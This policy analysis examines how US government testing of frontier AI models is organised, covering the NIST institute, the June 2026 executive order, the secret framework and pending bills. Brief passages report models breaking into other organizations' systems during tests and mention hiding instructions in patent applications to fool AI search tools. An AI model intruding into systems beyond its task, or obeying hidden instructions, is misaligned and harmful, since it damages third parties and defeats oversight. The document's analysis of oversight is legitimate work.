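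In September 2023, NIST, the USPTO and the International Trade Administration opened a public inquiry with the notice *Joint ITA-NIST-USPTO Collaboration Initiative Regarding Standards* (2023). *September 20* (2023), a USPTO bulletin about the inquiry's public listening session, says the answers would help the Commerce Department carry out the White House's strategy on standards for critical and emerging technologies.

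The agencies asked how much American firms take part in international standards work and how easily American industry can adopt the resulting standards, according to the USPTO's *Deadline for stakeholder comments on standards and intellectual property extended* (2023). They were especially interested in smaller companies. Some of the questions, which the American Economic Association reposted, concerned disputes over FRAND licenses. The agencies planned to use the answers to decide what to work on together.

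The inquiry covered standards and patents in general, and the institute had no part in planning it. The agencies opened it seven weeks before Gina Raimondo announced the institute, and comments closed on November 6, five days after her announcement.

### Contact since the institute's founding

The USPTO and the institute do not appear to have announced any agreement or joint project as of late 2026. The institute's testing agreements are with AI developers, and the USPTO does not belong to TRAINS, the institute's testing group of federal agencies. Squires told Congress in March 2026 that he had set up an AI Policy Working Group, but all its members come from within the USPTO. He did not mention NIST or the institute when he discussed AI policy and standards.

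The USPTO has had some contact with other parts of NIST. The USPTO's *AI Strategy* of January 2025 describes the agency's AI work as consistent with the Information Technology Laboratory's AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST's standards staff also organize "Partnering in Standards" with AIPLA, an event mainly for federal employees. The April 2026 agenda included sessions on patents in standards and on AI (NIST, 2026). The speakers came from NIST, private companies, law firms and standards organizations, but none came from the USPTO. USPTO staff may have attended, but NIST relied on private lawyers to explain patents even though the USPTO, which is also in the Department of Commerce, employs thousands of patent experts.

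The USPTO lacks contact with the institute mainly because neither needs the other's findings. Examiners can't use a test of a model's chemistry skills to decide who conceived a molecule, and the institute doesn't need to know the inventor's name to judge the model. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the USPTO generally keeps new applications secret for 18 months and the institute promises developers not to reveal what it learns about unreleased models. The USPTO also has little financial reason to seek a partnership with NIST, since applicants' fees fund it.

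The USPTO's own use of AI would be a better reason to work together. Since July 2025 it has required an AI search for earlier inventions on every patent application. If the search tools regularly miss relevant documents, examiners will grant patents they should have refused. The Information Technology Laboratory, which already tests text search systems, could measure how often the tools miss such documents. The institute could test whether applicants can fool the tools by hiding instructions in an application, much as it already tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents.

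## Classified testing and White House direction since June 2026

Until June 2026, the institute was the office AI developers dealt with when the government wanted to test a new model. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the lead on testing models' cyber abilities to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA collects electronic intelligence for the Pentagon and protects its secret networks, while CISA helps defend civilian networks. White House officials have also taken more control of the institute since then.

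### How the order came about

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes how this alarmed an administration that had tried to minimize regulation. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

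On May 5, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make developers submit their models for vetting. They thought it could set up a voluntary system with tools that the institute and CISA already had. The institute announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same day, while the White House was still considering an order to create an AI working group (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

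Trump planned to sign an order later in May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China. According to Just Security, the order he later signed cut the government review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out a mandate, though the earlier draft was also voluntary.

### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

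Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules on testing. It gave the secretaries of the treasury, defense and homeland security 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system. The defense secretary was to act through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA.

The three had to consult the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. They also had to consult the president's science adviser and the secretary of commerce, who was to act through the director of NIST. They did not need Commerce's consent. The order does not mention the institute.

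Clause (a) calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests and threshold are secret, but the public benchmark ExploitBench can illustrate how such a rule might work. A threshold of 50% on that benchmark would cover Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2%, but not OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7%.

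Because the tests are classified, developers cannot train their models on the questions, and testers can use software flaws that the government knows about and the public does not. But outside researchers cannot check whether the tests are sound or whether the threshold makes sense. Developers also have to ask the government whether a model is covered, while chip exporters can use a published formula to work out whether a chip needs a license.

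The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Commerce is not on this list, so NIST can comment on how the process works but has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set. The order does not specify who then applies the threshold to a particular model, but applying it should leave much less to decide than setting it.

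The definition of "covered frontier model" includes only cyber abilities. A model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Clause (b) calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to find out whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so these partners can find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before attackers do. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organizations that might need access to such models.

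The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often get the end of this period wrong. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to everyone else on November 15, the government could have it from September 1, 75 days before the public.

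Thirty days is enough for some tests, but would be too short for an uplift trial with hundreds of participants. The institute's report on GLM-5.2 was ready 22 days after Z.ai released the model. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the review might be too short to find every risk, and that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers stayed out.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so it did not stop Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick from using export law against Anthropic ten days later.

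Section 3 does not specify what happens if the tests find something alarming. The government gains no power to delay the release, and the developer does not have to fix the problem. The order also provides no new money. Even so, NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the benchmark is a foundation for compulsory rules, because such rules would need a way to measure when a model is too dangerous. The benchmark can serve that purpose only if Congress later passes a law and the classified tests work.

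### What moved and what stayed

The order left in place the institute's role as industry's main contact for testing, but it gave the same companies a second point of contact in the government.

| Function | Before the order | Since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with developers on testing | Mainly the institute | The institute under its own agreements; Treasury, the NSA and CISA under the order's framework |
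| Deciding which models need special attention for cyber risks | The institute and the developers, under their agreements | The NSA director, through a classified threshold |
| Cyber testing | The institute led the unclassified work | A classified benchmark under security agencies; the institute still runs its own tests |
| Biological and chemical testing | The institute, with experts from other agencies | No change under the order |
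| Testing Chinese models | The institute | The institute |
| Choosing who gets a powerful model early | The developer | The developer, with the government if it joins the framework |
| Writing guidelines on evaluation | The institute | The institute |

The institute lost its lead on cyber risks, which had become the government's most urgent concern about AI. It lost less on classified work, because President Biden had already assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA in 2024. But in October Reuters described the institute as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, without saying what the role was.

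Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that followed the same pattern. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to consult the president's science adviser and work with industry to secure data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The AI Action Plan had earlier named NIST and the institute among those leading work on data center security.

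Giving the NSA a large part in cyber testing makes sense because its staff know how foreign governments attack networks and can compare a model's abilities with methods that the institute's staff may not be allowed to see. But the institute already had agreements with most of the leading developers and experience testing their models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defense agencies and leaves NIST, which has the established testing team, in a supporting role. Some administration officials similarly thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

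### The halt to public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The institute could still test models internally and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

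According to the Journal, the officials acted amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can do might help a criminal choose one, though this is a weaker reason to withhold reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. The institute already kept its results for unreleased American models confidential, so there was little publication to stop.

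Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on June 26. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let the agency and the institute work together and to allow the institute's research to be published "to the extent possible". Budd argued that the reports help outside researchers and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and sent only a copy to Lutnick, whose department includes the institute.

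The halt was less complete than some later reports suggest. The institute's reports on three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came out in July or later, after the instruction to stop, yet the Associated Press wrote on November 8 that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". Officials either made an exception for Chinese models or relaxed the halt within about six weeks, and they have not publicly explained which.

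The institute also continued to publish on methods. On November 24, sixteen days after the Associated Press story, it released its draft on measuring uplift. A company can use the draft to design a better trial, but the draft does not include the results of the government's own tests.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the halt changed in practice for American models, because the institute had published no full report on one since 2024. Its reports on Chinese models still gave some American scores, but only for comparison, so the public knows more about how the government rates Chinese models than American ones.

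### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials met companies the next day to go through the final version, which Semafor expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the institute's work probably shaped it, although the order put other agencies in charge.

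The White House chose not to publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

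CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner's last question matters for the institute's partnership with Britain, which has included joint tests of unreleased models. If the framework treats foreign governments as outsiders, the British testers may have to wait until after the American review or the public release. Axios asked the British government about this in August and got no answer.

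The secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. Nolan (2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who got a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right had joined in asking for the text. Larger competitors have read the framework, but a small company training a model that finds software flaws unusually well would not know whether to approach the government, what it would have to promise, or how long it might have to delay a product.

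The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use or who the trusted partners are. The case for secrecy differs among these. Publishing the test questions would ruin the tests, and publishing a list of partners might help attackers choose targets. Publishing the application procedure or the confidentiality rules seems much less dangerous.

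The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it depends on developers' cooperation. That explains why it omits Chinese companies, but not why it omits American companies that publish their weights, whose models most need testing before release.

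### Is the framework really voluntary?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Next Web similarly describes the secret benchmark, secret threshold and 30-day preview as a gate that companies cannot publicly examine or challenge. CSIS, by contrast, reads the order as a light-touch measure that shows how much influence supporters of fast AI development still have.

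CSIS is right that the text of the order does not create a licensing system. The order contains no application, no approval decision and no penalty for going ahead without approval. A developer can legally release a covered frontier model without telling anyone.

Events since then support the critics more. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the administration reportedly asked OpenAI in early summer, before the framework existed, to release GPT-5.6 to a smaller group first. Lutnick had by then used export law against Anthropic, and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later cited that power as a reason for companies to follow the order's process.

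For a large American developer with a closed model, refusing to take part therefore carries a commercial risk, even if it breaks no law. This pressure comes from Commerce's export powers, not from the order. A developer might be able to resist by suing, but few companies would want to try that during a product launch.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed another voluntary agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the industry signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Trump signed his order on the term "super intelligence" the same day.

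The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and to hire an independent outside auditor to check whether they work. A committee of each company's board would review the reports from internal and outside auditors. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the accord covers protections against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to computers. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

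The accord's steps cover how a company runs itself, while the June order covers only what a model can do. An auditor could find, for example, that a developer's staff regularly ignore alarms from a test system, which a benchmark score would not show.

But a company that pays its own auditor and receives the report has considerable control over what happens next. The reported steps give the institute no part in choosing the auditors or checking their work, although it has more experience testing models than most auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name about ten people to oversee it. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will later become law.

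### Reporting to the White House

On October 12 Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior institute officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier, which would have been around April, before the order and the halt. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

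The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages. NIST still published the institute's draft of November 24, so any change had not removed the institute from NIST by then.

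In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI. The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads, according to the Washington Examiner. The White House also said Trump had asked his outside science advisers for a report on AI's risks. An institute official with a worrying test result now answers formally to the director of NIST and the secretary of commerce, and may also have to deal with Kratsios, Cairncross, the NSA and Clayton.

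Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could politicize decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons and might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology.

The institute was never legally independent, since a secretary of commerce could always give it orders or close it. Its findings were protected mainly by distance, because NIST's scientists usually work several levels below anyone whose job is to promote a policy. NIST's reputation also depends on accurate measurement, while that of White House advisers does not. One of the institute's proposed new supervisors had already told it to stop publishing. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would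 have difficulty telling because so few results have been published.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is plausible because, under the June order, Treasury, the NSA and CISA do the work, and the institute's views reach the White House through NIST and the secretary of commerce. An official working at the White House could explain a result directly to the people deciding whether to ask a company to delay a model.

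The argument about money is weaker because Congress decides the budget, and members of both parties may be reluctant to pay for tests whose results they cannot see. Moving three senior people would also leave such a small office short of senior staff, and the three would still depend on NIST's legal power to sign the agreements that let them test models.

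## Where should government testing of AI sit?

In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration which officials judge an AI model's risk and which of them decide whether a company may release it. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Gillibrand, asked about the roles of the Commerce Department, the institute, NIST, the NSA and CISA, among others. People disagree about what matters most in deciding where testing should sit. Some want to protect developers' willingness to share information, and others want testers to have access to secrets, the legal power to stop a release, or distance from officials who promote the industry. Members of Congress have introduced bills reflecting most of these views, but none had become law by early December.

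### Developers' trust in a laboratory

The case for leaving testing at NIST is that companies may share more with an office that cannot punish them than with a regulator. Developers hold most of the information a tester needs. Only they can supply an unreleased model without its safeguards, or describe a flaw they have found but not yet fixed. A law can make a company hand over certain records, but a company that fears punishment may disclose only what the law requires and have lawyers check every answer.

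The White House took a similar position in the spring of 2026. In its policy framework, it said Congress must "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and that it preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Some companies also dislike compulsory sharing. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require audits and accident reports. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted an industry objection to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements".

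The best evidence for this view is the cooperation the institute has obtained without legal power. At least five developers have signed agreements with it, and some have given it models with the safeguards removed. But no American regulator has tested their models, so it is unclear whether companies would have told a regulator less. Major developers have also provided information when required to, in a mandatory Commerce survey under President Biden.

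A more serious problem is that the Commerce Department could use the institute's confidential results to justify an export order like the one to Anthropic, which makes the institute less harmless than the argument assumes. Congress could bar the department from using such results against the company that supplied them. But it would probably make an exception for emergencies, and that exception would cover the results companies most want to hide.

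A bill from Obernolte, a California Republican, fits this argument best, because it would write the institute into law without making it a regulator. Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, double the maximum the institute could receive in 2026.

Obernolte thought the sum was too small for the institute's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He offered another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the committee, also wanted more money for the institute but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

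The bill would rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. The committee voted three months before the president's order on "super intelligence", so unless Congress changes the text, the law would replace the institute's third name with a fourth.

If the bill passed, a secretary could no longer close the institute just by issuing a press statement. The institute would stay in NIST at least until the secretary had studied whether to make it a separate agency of the department, and BIS would keep its present powers. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

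### Secrets and the security agencies

Supporters of testing by security agencies argue that much of the decisive evidence about a model's risks is available mainly to people at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, so those agencies should lead. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used internet router, for example, how much that should worry the government depends partly on whether foreign spies already know about the flaw. The NSA may know whether they do, but a tester at NIST probably does not. A tester without that evidence may raise an alarm over something that adversaries can already do, or miss something new.

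President Trump's June order on advanced models applies this reasoning to cyber risks. Two bills would also give security-related departments a larger role. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Department of Energy, which oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers whose systems exceeded a set amount of computing would have to take part before selling their models. Representative Ted Lieu's bill covers emergencies rather than routine testing, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some circumstances, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

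The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because most of the details a tester would need are secret. It is also strong for cyberattacks, although the American and British institutes learned a great deal about Kimi K3's hacking ability from a public benchmark and a simulated network. It is weaker for biology, where scientists work at universities and publish much of the relevant knowledge.

The institute can use secret evidence without moving to the agency that holds it. Some of its staff can get security clearances, and specialists from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy can already join its evaluations through the TRAINS group without taking control of them. The NSA would also have a conflict of interest as a tester, because it breaks into foreign networks and has its own use for a model that is good at finding software flaws.

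Secret tests are also hard to correct. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu reads the June order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. The order doesn't specify who decides which models meet the standard, but the NSA seems likely to do both, and if it does, her criticism is sound.

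Liu proposes bringing in assessors from federally funded research and development centers, which work mainly for a government sponsor under long-term contracts. Her candidates include parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

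The Pentagon would choose the assessors, who would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies that make the decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, where outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies approve them. Separately, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the qualifications for "trusted partners", the organizations that receive a powerful model early. A rural hospital could then find out how to qualify.

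The plan would make honest mistakes easier to catch, and it would not require publishing the test questions. It would do less against political pressure, because the Pentagon sponsors these centers and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money but considers both manageable. The order gives the government at most 30 days of access to a model before the first trusted partners get it, so the assessors would do better to check the benchmark in advance than to recheck every model.

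Under Liu's plan, the institute would keep its own tests and nothing would change at BIS. The administration could adopt most of the plan by amending the order, without waiting for Congress.

### The power to stop a release

The case for a regulator rests on four claims.

1. A test protects people only if someone can act on a bad result.
2. A developer can refuse a voluntary test or stop cooperating later.
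3. A developer has most reason to do so when its model looks dangerous and a competitor is about to launch.
4. The powers the government can use now, mainly export controls, fit the problem badly.

In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad group of other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, made this case to Senate leaders. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and they wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, calls the institute "an obvious choice" to decide whether a model is safe to release. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles for regulation (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell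 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Events in the summer of 2026 support the claims about cooperation. Meta had not signed a testing agreement by late June, and an official said Anthropic refused to pause the release of Fable 5.

The government can already hold back an American model, as its export order to Anthropic showed. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request and told the government which partners would get the model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limits "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress treats this as government approval in practice.

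A licensing law would give the government a clearer power to stop a release, but it could also limit how officials use that power. OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, whereas under a licensing law a company could read the criteria, know the deadline and appeal a refusal.

A power to block models does little good if the tester cannot keep up with releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal that would require an evaluation by the AI Safety Institute before release. The AI Safety Institute could not block a model, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore work only as well as the office's staffing allowed. If several companies launched models in the same month, such a small office might have to let some through untested. Removing the deadline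 would protect the public better, but it could delay safe models for months, and developers would have good reason to object.

Some supporters of regulation want licensed private testers instead. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) argues that private organizations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* adds that they have more expertise and capacity and that competition would push them to improve. Private testers can pay more than NIST. But competition could push them to please developers, so whether this approach works depends largely on how the government licenses them.

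### Three bills for a regulator in Commerce

Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, originally gave the licensing job to the institute. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had the institute oversee private auditors who regularly checked how well developers managed their risks, according to a commentary by the legal research group LawAI. This would have made the institute part of a regulatory system, while the codification bill Obernolte was supporting that same month kept it as a testing and research office.

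On July 23 they and four other members introduced the part on advanced models separately in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill gives the job to a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, and its definitions do not mention the institute. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would carry it out.

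The July text applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold BIS used in its abandoned reporting rule. It places duties on two sizes of company.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year |
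| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a licensed verification organization assess whether the plan is good enough |

The annual audit checks whether a company does what it promised. A company with a weak plan could pass, so the largest developers would also need the assessment, in which a verification organization judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. There is no agreed way to weigh the benefits against that risk. Two competent organizations could disagree about the same model because one expects more from its medical uses.

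To keep these organizations honest, the bill would let the under secretary revoke an organization's license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give organizations a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry.

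The July text also has two large gaps. A company must meet both financial tests to count as large, so one with no revenue could spend $10 billion on a powerful model and escape these duties, provided it had no affiliate with enough revenue. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for the same abilities.

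In an emergency, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one the company used only internally. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the July version would have stopped states from passing certain new AI laws, but the revised one leaves stronger state laws in place. They consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

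Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only a law could make every company accept them.

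The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT) released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The evaluators would test a model before the company released it and before employees used it in their own work. Testing before internal use matters because a model that helps write its successor can do harm before any customer sees it.

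Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary could block any that seemed too dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The institute could require a company to keep within limits on how fast its models' abilities grew and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this power would let the institute ban fully automated AI research.

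No NIST office has ever had such a power over the AI industry. The institute would have to decide how much improvement is too much, which is a political choice as well as a measurement. Its staff would also need detailed knowledge of a company's research, so the draft relies on evaluators inside the company rather than on voluntary disclosure.

Rep. Sara Jacobs defended the plan in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Maloy stressed that the bill would give companies clear rules and leave room for states to add their own. The plan's biggest weakness is that, although the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until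 July 2028.

### Independence from a department that sells AI

All three bills would leave the regulator in the Commerce Department. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024, would have put an AI Safety Review Office there too, but it did not pass. Commerce is a convenient place because it already has the institute's testers and BIS's enforcement staff. But the secretary also has to promote American AI exports, and the institute itself must oppose foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

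Critics fear that a secretary with these jobs will want good news about American models and bad news about Chinese ones. Lutnick's one-sided summary of the 2025 DeepSeek study supports that fear. So does the pause in the institute's public reports, which Congress began asking about in August, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. But the institute has also published some findings that did not suit Lutnick.

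The Associated Press compares the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. That work also began under the secretary of commerce, who was given the powers by a 1966 vehicle safety law, and it moved to the new Department of Transportation the next year.

NHTSA has combined testing with legal power, with considerable success. In 2015 it estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States since 1960. The estimate includes technologies that carmakers adopted before any rule required them, so regulation accounts for only part of the total. Still, NHTSA's long record is good evidence that an agency with the power to punish an industry can also test its products well.

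But NHTSA can get a car without the carmaker's trust by buying one from a dealer, much as the institute can download an open-weight model. The institute cannot buy an unreleased model, so the argument for a trusted laboratory is stronger for tests before release than for tests afterward. Carmakers certify that a new car meets the standards and can sell it without NHTSA's approval, but NHTSA can order a recall if the car does not meet them. A developer can similarly withdraw a closed AI model after release, but not an open-weight one.

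NHTSA remained subject to politics after leaving Commerce, since the secretary of transportation also serves at the president's pleasure. Its crash results are credible mainly because it publishes its test procedures and names the cars, and because insurers run their own crash tests, which can expose its mistakes. Congress could give the institute some of the same protection while keeping it in Commerce by requiring it to report on American models soon after their release. If an agency outside Commerce kept its tests secret, people might still distrust its findings.

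How the people in charge are appointed would matter too. The Senate must confirm the director of NIST, but under the July text of the FRONTIER Act the secretary alone would appoint the under secretary who licensed the verification organizations. The bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general ask for companies' reports. Trahan's office said of a similar plan in the June draft that the states would share enforcement so that the federal government was not "a single point of failure". A state could then act on a danger that Commerce chose to ignore.

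The same concern about who chooses the tester applies to private auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Under the September accord, the companies hire the auditors themselves. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also let a company pay its annual auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. That rule would prevent the worst conflicts of interest, but an auditor would still know it could lose the company as a client.

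### What each proposal would change

The proposals would affect BIS mostly indirectly. It would keep its control over chips under all of them, but a commerce secretary who could suspend an American model under a new law would have much less reason to stretch export law as Lutnick did with Anthropic.

| Proposal | The institute | NIST | BIS | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codification bill | Gains a basis in law and more authorized money, but no power over developers | Keeps the institute for now | No change | House Science Committee approved it in June; not law |
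| FRONTIER Act | Unclear; the July text gives regulation to a new under secretary | Could see the department's main AI work move elsewhere | Less need to use export law on American models | July version stalled in committee; Trahan has a revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Would work alongside private testers and a licensing system | Keeps its standards work | Less need to use export law on American models | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
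| SAFE AI Act | Gains power to set limits for developers | Would have to house a regulator or give up the institute | Less need to use export law on American models | Discussion draft |
| Liu's plan for outside assessors | Keeps its own tests | Writes the criteria for trusted partners | No change | Think-tank proposal from October |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. This deadline matters less for the SAFE AI Act because its sponsors have not yet introduced it.

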